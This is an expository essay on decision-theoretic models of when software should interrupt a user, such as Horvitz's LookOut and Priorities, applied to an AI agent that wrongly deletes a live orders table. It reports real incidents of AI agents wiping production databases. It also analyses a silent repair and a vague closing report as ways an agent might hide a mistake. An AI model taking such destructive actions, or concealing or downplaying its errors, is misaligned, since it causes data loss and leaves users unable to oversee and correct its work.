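# When software should interrupt its user: decision-theoretic models and their use for an AI agent's own mistakes

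## Interruptions in systems where user and software share control

In the study of human-computer interaction, an interruption is any message from software that draws a user's attention away from what they are doing. Since the late 1990s, researchers have treated the choice to interrupt as a decision under uncertainty, in which the designer weighs the message's benefit to the user against the disruption to their attention. The same choice now comes up with AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with their own access to files, databases and other tools. An agent may work for hours while its user does something else, and may make a mistake during that time.

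Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy its database by merging duplicate columns and deleting unused tables. At 11:00 the agent deletes the table of live customer orders by mistake. It notices at once and restores a 10:00 backup within a minute, and the company's website carries on as before. But any orders placed between 10:00 and 11:00 are now missing, and the agent has no record of how many there were, if any. Its user, the operations manager, is busy with a budget and plans to look at the agent's work when it finishes, at about 15:00. Should the agent stop and tell her now?

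Real cases like the first half of this story are easy to find. In July 2026 a developer gave Claude Opus 5, a model made by Anthropic, direct access to the live database of a personal website. As Antipov (2026) recounts in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, the agent ran a command in Prisma, a tool for changing a database's structure. The command needs a disposable "shadow" database, which Prisma empties before it starts. The agent gave it the live database, so the command wiped all 22 tables. The agent first wrote that it had to stop and check for damage, then told the developer that the database was gone and that it was at fault. Backups and other sources restored only part of the data. This whole account rests on the developer's Reddit post; the summary in the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* (2026) also gives the developer as its source.

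Three months earlier, a coding agent did more damage to PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* (2026), the agent deleted the production database and its backups with a single call to the company's cloud provider, and customers lost reservations. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reported a similar accident with a tool from Replit.

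Anyone would soon have noticed a loss that large. The orders table is a harder case because the repair nearly worked. The website runs and the table is back, so the manager may never notice the gap unless someone points it out.

### How mixed initiative came out of a quarrel about agents

The manager and her agent form a mixed-initiative system, in which either the user or the software may take the next step in a shared task. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* (Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones, 2002) gives the example of a telephone line for ordering pizza. The system asks what size the caller wants, and the caller replies that he would like a sausage pizza. A rigid system would stall, but a mixed-initiative one notes the topping, asks again about the size and later skips the question about toppings. The caller has steered the conversation for one turn. Researchers disagree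 about how much more than this an interaction needs to count as mixed-initiative, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues leave the question open.

Work on mixed initiative goes back to the 1970s, but it became important to interface designers through a dispute over how much a computer should do unasked. Shneiderman and Maes debated this question at two conferences (*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, 1997). Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at visible objects and acts on them in quick, small, reversible steps, with immediate feedback. His main example was FilmFinder, which plots about 1,500 films as coloured dots by year and popularity and lets the user narrow them down with sliders. He repeatedly stressed responsibility, arguing that people who can see and predict what the system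 does will answer for the result.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, which are programs that learn a user's habits, take the initiative, and keep running while the user does other things. One of her agents, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. The owner of a music CD could tell it to ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months, and then leave it to run. Maes argued that people at some point have to delegate, because computers now connected them to a vast network that changed by the hour, most new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She said she wouldn't repair her car's engine herself even if the car had a perfect interface for doing so.

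Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than their billing as opponents suggested. Maes called agents and direct manipulation complementary, and said that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman accepted that adaptive programs might do useful work in the background, as long as the user interface stayed predictable.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed more about errors. When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, Maes said she had deliberately picked problems where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting a web page the user doesn't care for, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Shneiderman pointed to nuclear control rooms, where operators who can't predict what the automation will do tend to switch it off. An agent with write access to a company's orders is far from the low-risk problems Maes chose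 in 1997. It is also far from Shneiderman's reversible steps, since restoring a dropped table from a backup loses any changes made after that backup.

Marti Hearst, introducing the essays by Allen, Horvitz and colleagues in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (1999), described mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. She suggested that it "might turn out to be the missing link" between artificial intelligence and interface design.

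Most of the difficulty lies in deciding what time is most appropriate. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), by the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, addressed this problem directly. Horvitz complained that interface agents guessed badly at what users wanted, took too little account of the costs and benefits of acting, and acted at bad moments. His system, LookOut, read the email message a user had just opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar with an appointment filled in.

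LookOut's worst mistake was opening an unwanted calendar window, but agents in the 2020s do far more between the user's checks. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes mixed-initiative systems as shifting from user-led tools towards agent-led work. According to the paper, most current agents either wait for users to notice a problem or ask for help only when they cannot proceed. Neither approach helps the operations manager, because she isn't watching and the agent can proceed once the table has been restored.

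*Calm Agent* (2026) starts from a user much like her, who is busy with other work and gives the agent only intermittent attention. In its design, the agent calls the user back when the task needs clarification or a decision. It is unclear whether a missing hour of orders calls for either.

The orders table case also exposes a gap in the older research. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) credits work on mixed initiative with the sharpest early statement of the timing problem, but notes that authority and consent were never the main subject of that work. Whether an agent *may* decide for itself that a lost hour isn't worth mentioning is a question about authority, and somebody has to answer it before a calculation about timing can be decisive.

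### Expected utility

The choice between telling the manager at 11:00 and waiting until 15:00 depends on each option's expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The rule is to choose the option with the higher expected utility.

Minutes of the manager's time will serve as the unit, with losses as negative numbers. Say that a message costs her 5 minutes, mostly in finding her way back into the budget. Say there is a 20% chance that the lost hour contained any orders. If it did, recovering them takes 20 minutes at 11:00, but 120 minutes at 15:00, by which time the warehouse has skipped them and customers have started to ring. If the hour was empty, there is nothing to recover. Reading the news at 15:00 adds no cost, since she will be going through the agent's work then anyway. (All of these figures are made up.)

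- Telling her at 11:00: 0.2 × (−25) + 0.8 × (−5) = −9 minutes.
- Waiting until 15:00: 0.2 × (−120) + 0.8 × 0 = −24 minutes.

Telling her at once is better by 15 minutes, even though four times out of five she needn't have stopped. If the same mistake had only a 2% chance of causing lost orders, as it might at a company that sells almost nothing in the morning, telling her at once would come to −5.4 minutes and waiting to −2.4, so the agent should wait. Horvitz's threshold model turns such comparisons into a cut-off probability, so the software only has to check whether the probability is above or below the cut-off.

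The 20% estimate is suspect because it most likely comes from the agent, which had previously estimated that the table was safe to delete. Measuring outcomes in minutes of work is also suspect. It counts the phone calls and the re-entered orders, but leaves out a manager's wish to know that her agent deleted the orders table, whether or not she could do anything about it. Expected utility can include that wish. Horvitz scored outcomes from zero to one and let users set the values, so a user could in principle give silence as low a score as she liked, but someone would have to think of doing so.

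### Pausing, telling and asking

"Interrupting" at 11:00 could mean that the agent halts, reports the problem or waits for instructions. These acts have different drawbacks, and the agent can do any of them without the others, although people usually picture them together.

The agent can pause its work without interrupting the user. It stops deleting tables while it compares the restored table with the rest of the database, and the manager, busy with her budget, sees no sign of the pause.

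An alert is a message that gives the user information and needs no answer. An agent can send one about its own mistake without pausing its work. For example, it might write "I deleted the orders table and restored it from the 10:00 backup; orders since then may be missing" and go on merging columns elsewhere.

The agent can also ask the user for information or a decision without pausing its work or disclosing its mistake. For example, it might ask the manager whether the payment provider keeps its own list of orders, then work on tables unrelated to orders while it waits for the reply. She could answer and never learn why it asked. Any question reveals at least that the agent lacks a certain fact, but it need not reveal the mistake. So requiring an agent to ask whenever it is unsure does not guarantee that its user finds out what went wrong.

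The developer's agent in the Prisma accident paused and told. Neither of the two messages that Antipov reports contained a question.

Older systems already distinguished between telling the user something and asking. LookOut could run with an animated character on the screen. When LookOut's estimate was high enough, the character announced that it had a calendar view ready. At lower estimates, the character asked whether the user wanted one, and if the user didn't answer, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. Ramakrishnan and colleagues likewise distinguish "unsolicited reporting", where one party volunteers information out of turn, from the side conversation that a system starts when it has not understood and needs clarification.

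*Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions* (1997) adds a distinction between taking the lead in a conversation and taking the lead in the task. In its example, a student has a plan for choosing courses that won't work. An adviser who points this out briefly takes the lead in the conversation, and one who also proposes other courses takes the lead in the task as well. Similarly, an agent that says "The last hour of orders is missing" takes the lead only in the conversation, but if it adds "and I am going to rebuild it from the payment records", it also takes the lead in the task.

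Users also interrupt software. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tests how well agents cope when users interrupt them partway through a long web task to add, revise or withdraw a request. The agent then has to follow new instructions, a problem to which the models of attention discussed here barely apply.

The direction in which information flows matters most for those models. Telling moves information from the agent to the user. Its value depends on what the user can do with the news and how long they would have taken to find out otherwise, and models of the net value of an alert cover this case. Asking moves information from the user to the agent. It helps the task only if some possible answer would change what the agent does next, and the theory of the value of information measures this benefit. Pausing moves no information, but it keeps the agent from building further work on a damaged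 table and delays the finish.

In the case of the orders table, the agent should both tell the manager what happened and ask her about the repair, because each has information the other lacks. The agent's log shows that the table was gone and that the backup was an hour old. The manager knows whether a sale was running that morning, and whether a lost order means a mild apology or a broken contract. If the agent only tells her about the loss, it may still choose a poor repair. Asking alone may lead to a good repair but leave her unaware that anything went wrong.

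### What counts as a mistake, and what can follow it

Here, a mistake is an action or omission by an agent that departs from what the user asked for or intended, including an unintended side effect. A mistake need not cause harm. Dropping the orders table would have been a mistake even if the lost hour had contained no data. Deleting a table because the manager explicitly asked for it would not be a mistake, even if she later regretted it. The agent also need not notice its mistake. Its failure to take a fresh backup before it began deleting tables may well count as a second mistake if the manager would have expected a backup, though nothing in the story suggests that the agent noticed it.

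An agent that has detected a mistake has roughly four options. It can correct the mistake without telling the user (a silent repair). It can wait to mention the mistake in the closing report, the summary it gives the user when the task ends, which is at 15:00 in the manager's case. It can alert the user immediately and keep working. Or it can pause and ask the user.

These categories are less distinct than their labels suggest. Restoring the 10:00 backup is a complete repair only if no orders came in after it, and the agent cannot tell that from the table alone. If it wrongly assumes there were none and says nothing, the manager is left with an unrepaired fault and no warning. A closing report can also fail to warn the manager. "Database tidied, one table restored from backup" is true, but a manager skimming it at 15:00 could easily miss that an hour of orders may be gone.

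## Acting, asking or doing nothing

Before the agent deleted the orders table, it had a simpler choice between deleting it, asking the manager whether she still needed it, and leaving it alone. Horvitz's 1999 paper describes a model for choices like this, which he built for the email assistant LookOut. Less was at stake in LookOut's choices, and the arithmetic is easier to follow.

Horvitz's patent on the same method, *Decision-theoretic approach to harnessing text classification for guiding automated action*, gives the example of a message from Bob that reads "How about lunch on Thursday?" The software could put "Lunch with Bob" in the calendar for Thursday at noon, ask the user first, or do nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants to schedule something, given the evidence in the message.

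### The threshold for acting

Leave asking aside for a moment. The user either has the goal or doesn't, and the software either acts or doesn't, which makes four outcomes. Horvitz gives each one a utility between zero and one. Suppose the values are these (I.e. invented, like the others in this section's examples):

- u(act, goal) = 1. The appointment appears, and the user wanted it.
- u(act, no goal) = 0. An unwanted appointment covers whatever the user was reading.
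- u(no act, goal) = 0.2. The user has to open the calendar and type the appointment in.
- u(no act, no goal) = 1. Nothing happens, and nothing should.

The expected utilities are then:

- Acting: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p
- Doing nothing: p × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 0.8p

The two are equal when p = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. Horvitz calls this the threshold probability, p*. The software should act when p is above p* and do nothing when p is below it.

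A general formula makes it easier to see what p* depends on. Let the harm be what the user loses if the software acts when it shouldn't, which is u(no act, no goal) − u(act, no goal). Let the benefit be what the user gains if it acts when it should, u(act, goal) − u(no act, goal). Acting and doing nothing are equally good when p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm, so

p* = harm / (harm + benefit).

In the example, the harm is 1 and the benefit is 0.8. Doubling both would not change the threshold, which depends only on their ratio.

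### Adding a question

The software can also ask, "Shall I schedule this?" If the user has the goal, they say yes and get the appointment after a short delay, so u(ask, goal) = 0.8. If they don't, they only have to say no, so u(ask, no goal) = 0.7. The expected utility of asking is 0.8p + 0.7(1 − p), or 0.7 + 0.1p.

Its value hardly changes with p, because a question turns out tolerably either way. Comparing it with the other two options gives two thresholds:

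- Asking equals doing nothing when 0.7 + 0.1p = 1 − 0.8p, at p = 0.3/0.9, or about 0.33.
- Asking equals acting when 0.7 + 0.1p = p, at p = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78.

So the software does nothing below 0.33, asks between 0.33 and 0.78, and acts above 0.78. The old threshold of 0.56 no longer matters, because it falls in the middle of the range where asking is best.

That range can disappear. Suppose the user is busy and any question is more of a nuisance, so that both utilities of asking drop by 0.3, to 0.5 and 0.4. Asking is then worth between 0.4 and 0.5 whatever p is, while the better of acting and doing nothing is always worth at least 0.56, its value at the point where the two are equal. Asking is therefore never best, and the software goes back to the single threshold between acting and doing nothing. With these numbers, lowering both utilities of asking by any equal amount greater than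 0.2 has the same effect.

At p = 0.6, the software would have asked a user with time to spare, but it now gives the busy user an appointment without asking. This odd result comes from assuming that being busy makes questions worse but not unwanted appointments. If an unwanted appointment also gets worse by 0.3, the harm rises to 1.3 and the threshold for acting rises to about 0.62. At p = 0.6 the software then does nothing, which is probably what a busy person would prefer. (The new utility is −0.3, which is off Horvitz's scale, but rescaling all the values would fix that without moving any threshold.) Later researchers have used experiments to measure how much harm an interruption does.

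### What moves the thresholds

Horvitz describes three ways in which the user's circumstances change the utilities. When the user is focused on another task, an unwanted action is worse, so the threshold for acting rises, as in the previous example. When the user is in a hurry, going without help is worse. If u(no act, goal) falls from 0.2 to 0 in the original example, the benefit of acting rises to 1 and the threshold drops from 0.56 to 0.5. On a larger screen, unwanted windows are less annoying because they cover less of the user's work. If u(act, no goal) rises from 0 to 0.4 in the original example, the harm falls to 0.6 and the threshold drops from 0.56 to 0.43.

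Haste and focus often occur together, but they have opposite effects on the threshold. The operations manager with her budget may be both rushed and absorbed, so a designer who knows only that she is "busy" can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

### Where LookOut got its probability

LookOut estimated p with a linear support vector machine, which learns from labelled examples to separate two kinds of text. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar and half not. The patent adds clues from outside the text. A message about a meeting counts for more if it comes from the user's manager, or if it is addressed to the user alone rather than to a large group.

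The thresholds only work if p is accurate, meaning that about eight in ten of the messages given 80% really do call for the calendar. Training the classifier on an even split of scheduling and other messages can make p inaccurate, because few inboxes are evenly split. Suppose that only 5% of a user's messages call for the calendar. When this classifier gives a message 80%, the text is four times as typical of scheduling messages as of other messages. Multiplying the real odds of 5 to 95 by four gives 20 to 95, or a probability of about 17%. With the utilities above, the software should act at 80% and do nothing at 17%.

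A designer can correct for this. LookOut also saved a message as a relevant example if the user opened the calendar soon enough after reading it. Retraining on such messages could bring the estimates closer to the user's habits.

Horvitz also studied when LookOut should make its offer, since even a good guess distracts a user who is still reading the message. He recorded how long several users spent on a message before calling up the scheduling service themselves. This time rose with message length along an S-shaped curve. LookOut used a default version of the curve to decide how long to wait before making an offer, and could fit a new one to each user.

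### What a hand-set threshold implies

LookOut's users could set the two thresholds directly instead of entering utilities. In the patent's example, the thresholds are 0.4 and 0.7, so a message with a probability of 0.6 leads to a suggestion the user has to approve. The patent also describes a user who can't tolerate errors and sets the upper threshold at 0.9, and a more trusting user who sets it at 0.7 to be asked less often.

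Horvitz points out that a threshold chosen in this way still assumes some set of utilities. The formula gives their ratio. At the upper threshold, the software is choosing between acting and asking, so the harm is what the user loses when it acts on an unwanted guess instead of asking, and the benefit is what the user gains when it skips a needless question. A threshold of 70% implies that the harm is two and a third times the benefit. A threshold of 90% implies that it is nine times the benefit, though few people who drag a slider to 90% have that ratio in mind.

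A fixed threshold also applies the same ratio to everything, which is dangerous when the stakes vary. Suppose the database agent is 95% sure that a scratch table is unused and 95% sure that the orders table is unused, and that deleting an unused table saves the manager 5 minutes. She would lose 10 minutes if the agent wrongly deleted the scratch table and 1,000 minutes if it wrongly deleted the orders table. If the agent can only delete a table or leave it alone, the thresholds are 10/15, or 67%, for the scratch table and 1,000/1,005, or 99.5%, for the orders table. The agent should therefore delete only the scratch table, but a single threshold of 90% would lead it to delete both.

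In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about agents built on language models. They call confidence thresholds brittle because someone has to tune them for each task, and they fault other methods for ignoring differences in stakes. Their own method estimates the benefit of asking each question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including medical diagnosis and flight booking.

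### Keeping poor guesses cheap

Horvitz's paper opens with twelve design principles, two of which concern mistakes. The first is to limit the harm from poor guesses. LookOut waited for an answer before giving up, and how long it waited depended on how probable the user's goal was. It waited a little longer if it heard the user say "hmmm". In manual mode, it could show a red check mark on its icon whenever it would otherwise have acted. The user could hover over the icon to see what it would have done, or ignore it.

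Making mistakes less harmful raises u(act, no goal), which lowers the threshold for acting. The designer then gets more useful automation from the same classifier. This is often easier than building a more accurate one.

The other principle is to do less, but do it correctly, when the details are uncertain. If LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant day, week or month and left the rest to the user. Suppose the user certainly wants to schedule something, and that an appointment on the right day is worth 1, one on the wrong day 0.1, and a view of the right week 0.7. If LookOut has a 50% chance of picking the right day, filling in the appointment is worth 0.55 on average, so the week view is better. Filling in the appointment is better only if that chance exceeds two in three.

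The database agent had a similar option. It could have renamed the table it believed to be unused and deleted it a week later if nothing had broken. Renaming the orders table by mistake would still have disrupted the website, but reversing the rename would have restored every order already in the table.

### Lumière and the Office Assistant

Before LookOut, Horvitz worked on Lumière, a Microsoft research project that began in 1993 and tried to infer when people using office software needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes an early study in which human experts played the part of the software. The experts sat in a separate room, watched people work in Excel, and typed advice that appeared on a second monitor.

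Bad advice misled both the users and the experts. Although the users knew that the help system was experimental, they often took its advice seriously even when it was wrong, and began to try the features it mentioned. The experts then assumed they had guessed the user's goal correctly and sent more advice of the same kind. With practice, the experts became more cautious and learned to write "if you are trying to do x, then..." and to break their advice into small steps.

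The Lumière prototype for Excel estimated the probability that the user wanted help. When that probability passed a threshold set by the user, a small window appeared with suggestions. If the user ignored the window, it showed a brief apology and closed. *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz's own account of the work, describes a "volume control" in the window, a slider from "bother me less" to "bother me more" that changed the threshold. The prototype could also wait until the end of a session and recommend reading on the problems it had detected. An agent might similarly save what it has to tell the user for a closing report.

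Microsoft based the Office Assistant in Office 97, best known for the paperclip Clippy, on Lumière. According to Horvitz and colleagues, the assistant's Bayesian models only supplied answers when the user asked, and the product did not use the probability that a user needed help, or the expected utility of offering it, to decide when to step in. Horvitz adds that the Office team put a fairly simple set of rules on top to bring the character forward with tips, and that the researchers feared this would distract people.

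Horvitz has an obvious interest in separating his research from the unpopular Office Assistant, but the 1998 paper described the omission while the Assistant was still a current product. Microsoft (2001) announced that Clippy would be off by default in Office XP, saying the new software was so easy to use that nobody needed him. The episode is poor evidence against utility thresholds, and no evidence for them, because the Assistant didn't use them to decide when to interrupt. Horvitz's 1999 paper reports studies of timing, but no trial of whether LookOut's thresholds left users better off.

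### One decision at a time

The model treats each message as a separate choice and scores doing nothing as if the software would never get another chance to act, though it often will. In the original example with p = 0.5, asking is the best of the three options, with a value of 0.75. But suppose that within a minute the user will either reach for the calendar or close the message, which will show whether they have the goal. If acting a minute late is worth 0.9 to a user who has the goal, waiting is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95, so the software should wait rather than ask.

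In *Proactive Service Agents*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this the option value of waiting. Their survey treats the choice between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting as a sequence of decisions under partial information, in which each action also changes what happens next. That effect mattered in the Lumière study, where the experts' advice changed the users' behaviour and the experts then took the changed behaviour as evidence of what the users had wanted all along.

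*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) compares two rules for language-model agents, one that looks one step ahead and one that plans over the whole run. In its simulation, where continuing carried a small penalty, the one-step rule called for help too often at the start. That result depends on the penalties chosen, and with different ones the whole-run rule itself strongly favoured getting help early. Other models for tasks with many steps deal with how to space checks.

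LookOut's model also treats the user's goal as uncertain but assumes that the software will do the job well. *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Horvitz, 2007) later listed the accuracy of the system's own solutions among the things it would have to reason about. Suppose the software botches three wanted appointments in ten, and a botched one is worth 0.1. Acting when the user wants an appointment is then worth 0.73 instead of 1. Asking first loses the same 0.27, because the software may still botch the job after the user says yes. The threshold between asking and acting therefore stays at 0.78, while the one between doing nothing and asking rises from 0.33 to 0.48.

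### Who supplies the utilities

Somebody has to choose the utilities, and users don't all want the same thing. Hui and Boutilier say in *Who's Asking For Help?* that it is hard to tailor software automatically, partly because people's needs and their preferences for interaction are uncertain. LookOut came with default utilities, and most users of most software never change the defaults.

Recent work still has to assume how much a question lowers the user's utility compared with a wrong guess. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models a user with n preferences, some of which the software asks about while it guesses the rest. If it asks k questions and gets B guesses wrong, the user's utility is n − k − B, so a question lowers utility as much as a wrong guess does. With ten preferences, asking three questions and guessing two of the others wrong gives a utility of 5, and so does asking nothing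 and guessing five wrong. The paper also tries other ratios between the two, but no single ratio would suit both the colour of a chart and the company's live orders.

Permission may not belong in the expected-utility calculation at all. If every outcome has a finite utility and acting is the best option when the user does have the goal, a high enough probability that she has it will justify acting. Tang and colleagues therefore treat permission as a hard limit on the available actions. In their framework, the agent keeps a record of what the user has authorised, for what purpose and until when, and only verified consent can extend that authorisation. If the manager had authorised the agent to delete only the tables on a list, and the orders table wasn't on it, the agent would not have been allowed to delete that table even with a 99.9% probability that she no longer needed it.

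## Alerting now, later or not at all

An agent that may delete only the tables on a list still has to decide when to tell its user what it has found. The threshold model fits this decision poorly because it treats doing nothing as final, whereas the user usually learns of the finding later anyway. The operations manager will go through the work at about 15:00 whatever happens, so an alert at 11:00 is worth only what she can do with the extra four hours.

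In *Attention-Sensitive Alerting*, Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel (2013; first presented in 1999), all at Microsoft, built a model around that delay. It compares how much an interruption now would disrupt the user with how much she would lose by finding out later. They wrote about e-mail, but the same calculation applies to any message that the user will read eventually.

### The cost of interrupting

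Software can rarely determine whether its user is concentrating, so the model lists the states her attention might be in, such as writing, browsing documents or sitting in a meeting, and assigns each one a probability and a cost of interruption. The expected cost of alerting her is the average of these costs, weighted by probability.

The Microsoft prototype got its probabilities from a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and the probabilities that link them. Its evidence included the user's calendar, the time of day, the active program, mouse and keyboard activity, and sounds in the office.

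Suppose there is a 60% chance that the manager is focused, in which case an alert costs her $4, and a 40% chance that she isn't, in which case it costs $0.50. (The dollar figures here are invented. Researchers have obtained real ones by asking people what they would pay to avoid an alert.) The expected cost of alerting her is

0.6 × $4 + 0.4 × $0.50 = $2.60.

### The cost of delay

Horvitz and his co-authors define the expected cost of delayed action as the expected utility of the user's best action if she learns the news now, minus the expected utility of her best action if she learns it at a later time t.

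By this definition, important news can have no cost of delay. If a supplier announces a price rise for next month and the manager would respond in the same way at 15:00 as at 11:00, she loses nothing by waiting. A trivial message, such as an offer of free cinema tickets that expires at noon, can have a high cost of delay.

To use the definition directly, someone would have to list every action the user might take and how each one would turn out at each time. The authors simplify by sorting messages into a few classes of urgency and giving each class a constant loss per hour. Say there is a 20% chance that a message is urgent and loses $10 an hour, and an 80% chance that it is routine and loses $1 an hour. Its expected loss rate r is

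0.2 × $10 + 0.8 × $1 = $2.80 an hour.

A constant rate is an approximation. The paper gives the example of a message about a meeting. Before the meeting, delay reduces the time left to prepare. Once the meeting has passed, most of the options are gone, so further delay usually does less harm.

### The net value of an alert

An alert saves the user the delay between now and when she would have found the message herself. This delay is called the time to discovery. Horvitz and colleagues calculate it from what they call the inspection interval, the time between one unprompted look and the next. If the manager checks her messages every 50 minutes and last checked 20 minutes ago, a message arriving now has a time to discovery of 30 minutes.

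The net value of an alert is the loss it prevents minus the expected cost of alerting:

net value = r × expected time to discovery − expected cost of alerting.

The software should send the alert if the result is positive. In the example:

- If the manager would otherwise look in 1.5 hours: $2.80 × 1.5 − $2.60 = +$1.60, so alert her.
- If she would look in half an hour: $2.80 × 0.5 − $2.60 = −$1.20, so hold the message.

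The two sides balance at about 56 minutes.

If the loss rate is constant, only the average time to discovery matters, and a few long absences can raise that average a lot. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the manager will look within 15 minutes and a 20% chance that she won't look for five hours. The average is 1.2 hours and the net value of alerting her is +$0.76, so the software should alert her even though she would probably have seen the message soon anyway.

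### Quieter alerts and bundled messages

The software described so far could send only one kind of alert. *Models of Attention in Computing and Communication* (Horvitz, Kadie and colleagues, 2016; first published in 2003) describes a later system, the Notification Platform, which repeated the calculation for each of the user's devices and each style of alert. For each combination, it accounted for the chance that the alert would never reach the user and for any content lost on the way, for example on a small screen. It then subtracted the cost of disruption and picked the option with the highest net value. A screenshot shows the results in dollars. Two instant messages were worth passing on, and the rest had a negative net value.

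Suppose the manager's software can either sound a chime and open a window, which costs her the usual $2.60, or put a line of text in the corner of her screen. The line costs her $0.50, but she has only a 40% chance of noticing it.

| Time to discovery | Chime and window | Line of text |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | −$1.20 | +$0.06 |
| 1 hour | +$0.20 | +$0.62 |
| 1.5 hours | +$1.60 | +$1.18 |

The quiet line is better until the time to discovery reaches 1.25 hours. Beyond that, the 60% chance that she misses the line outweighs the disruption from the chime.

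Bundling messages into one alert also lowers the cost of each message. An alert about three messages takes longer to read than an alert about one, but it breaks the user's concentration only once. Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel therefore add up the value of the messages and subtract a single cost, which depends on how many there are. If three messages each have a time to discovery of half an hour, each would save the manager $1.40, which is less than the $2.60 cost of a separate alert. Together they would save $4.20, so if the combined alert costs $3.20, sending it saves a net $1.00.

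That sum is for three messages that are ready at once. Suppose instead that they arrive ten minutes apart, and that the manager will look half an hour after the first. When the third arrives, she would see all three in ten minutes anyway, so the bundle saves her only $1.40. Waiting to bundle messages makes most sense when the user won't look for a long time, because the messages then lose little of their value during the wait.

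Horvitz and colleagues note that adding up the messages' values may overstate the total, because consecutive messages often concern the same thing. A user who reads "the server is down" gains nothing from an earlier message saying it was slow.

### How Priorities scored e-mail

The loss rate is the hardest input to supply, and the Microsoft group spent much of its effort estimating it. Its program Priorities gave every incoming e-mail an expected loss rate, which the researchers called expected criticality. Like LookOut, Priorities used a linear support vector machine. The researchers trained one on about 1,500 messages sorted by hand into roughly equal groups of high and low priority.

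Besides single words, the classifier could use clues that the researchers suspected would matter. These included whether the sender was the user's manager or a mailing list, and whether the user was the only recipient. Phrases like "as soon as possible" suggested urgency, as did the future tense, since a message with "can we meet" usually has a closer deadline than one with "we met". Odd punctuation and "Free!" suggested junk.

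The researchers first tested the classifier on 250 high-priority and 250 low-priority messages, all picked by a user from a large inbox, and plotted how often it made each kind of error. Then one of the researchers rated the urgency of 200 messages, received over three days, from 1 to 100. His ratings had a correlation of 0.9 with the program's scores.

This is a good result, but it rests on very little evidence. The only rater had helped design the system, and his three days of mail may not resemble anyone else's. A correlation is also the wrong measure for deciding when to alert. It shows that the program ranked messages much as he did, but it would still be 0.9 if every estimated loss rate were doubled. In the manager's example, that doubling would cut the break-even time from 56 minutes to 28. Training on equal piles could cause this kind of error, as it could with LookOut.

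Neither test measured whether the alerts left anyone better off, and the program's wide use at Microsoft doesn't settle that either. *Coordinate* (Horvitz, Koch and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 2002) reports that Microsoft staff began testing Priorities in 1998 and that its main functions later became a product called Outlook Mobile Manager. But users of Priorities set their own urgency thresholds for different situations, such as a higher one during meetings. The researchers calculated net value only in a separate test version, Priorities-Attend.

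### Predicting when the user will look

Priorities could also estimate how long its user would be away. It logged when he was at his computer. To predict his return, it looked up past absences that had lasted at least as long as the current one, at the same time of day and on the same kind of day. If it found too few, it broadened the search. A few weeks of records were enough for useful predictions. In one example, a user had been out of his office for several minutes in the afternoon, and the program calculated a 90% chance that he would return within another six minutes.

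Under the older rule, Priorities might wait 30 minutes before forwarding an urgent message to the user's phone. With forecasting, the user could have it forward the message at once if there was at least an 85% chance that he would be gone for a set length of time.

Coordinate, the successor to this forecaster, combined records from several devices with the user's calendar. It could predict when the user would next open their inbox, which provides the time to discovery used in the net-value formula. In a small published test, Coordinate was trained on one person's calendar and correctly predicted his attendance or absence for 92 of 100 further meetings. He had attended 64% of meetings overall. The paper gives no accuracy figure for predictions of when someone would next read e-mail.

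A later field study suggests that office workers usually check their e-mail very soon even without an alert. Iqbal and Horvitz (2010), in *Notifications and Awareness*, recorded how 20 Microsoft employees used their computers for two weeks, with e-mail alerts on in the first week and off in the second. With alerts off, they still went to Outlook, their e-mail and calendar program, 19.3 times an hour on average, or about once every three minutes. If delay costs $2.80 an hour, a three-minute wait costs $0.14, so an alert would have been worth sending only if the interruption cost almost nothing.

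People varied widely around the average. One participant said it would be a long time before they remembered to check, and by then they had "a ton of email to catch up on". With the alerts removed, 12 of the 20 participants went to Outlook less often and eight went more often.

The net-value formula treats the time to discovery as a fact about the user, but it partly depends on what the user expects from the software. The eight who looked more often had presumably relied on alerts to know when something had arrived. A user who relies on an agent in the same way may check its work less often and so take longer to find anything the agent fails to report.

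### Waiting until the user is free

The manager's $2.60 is an average over a bad moment and a good one. If the software can tell which kind of moment it is, it may do better by waiting for a good one. Bounded deferral holds the message while the user is busy, delivers it as soon as she is free, and interrupts her anyway if she is still busy when a time limit runs out.

Achlioptas and Horvitz (2005), in *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, worked out how to choose the limit. Their model has three parts:

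- c is what it costs to interrupt the user while she is busy. Interrupting her when she is free costs nothing. Where it does cost something, c is the difference, which for the manager is $4 − $0.50 = $3.50.
- f(t) is the loss if she learns the news a time t after it arrives.
- g(t) is the probability that she is still busy at time t.

Suppose the software sets the limit at t. With probability g(t) she is still busy then, and the total cost is c + f(t). Otherwise she became free at some earlier time s, and the cost is only f(s). Weighting each possibility by its probability gives the expected total cost:

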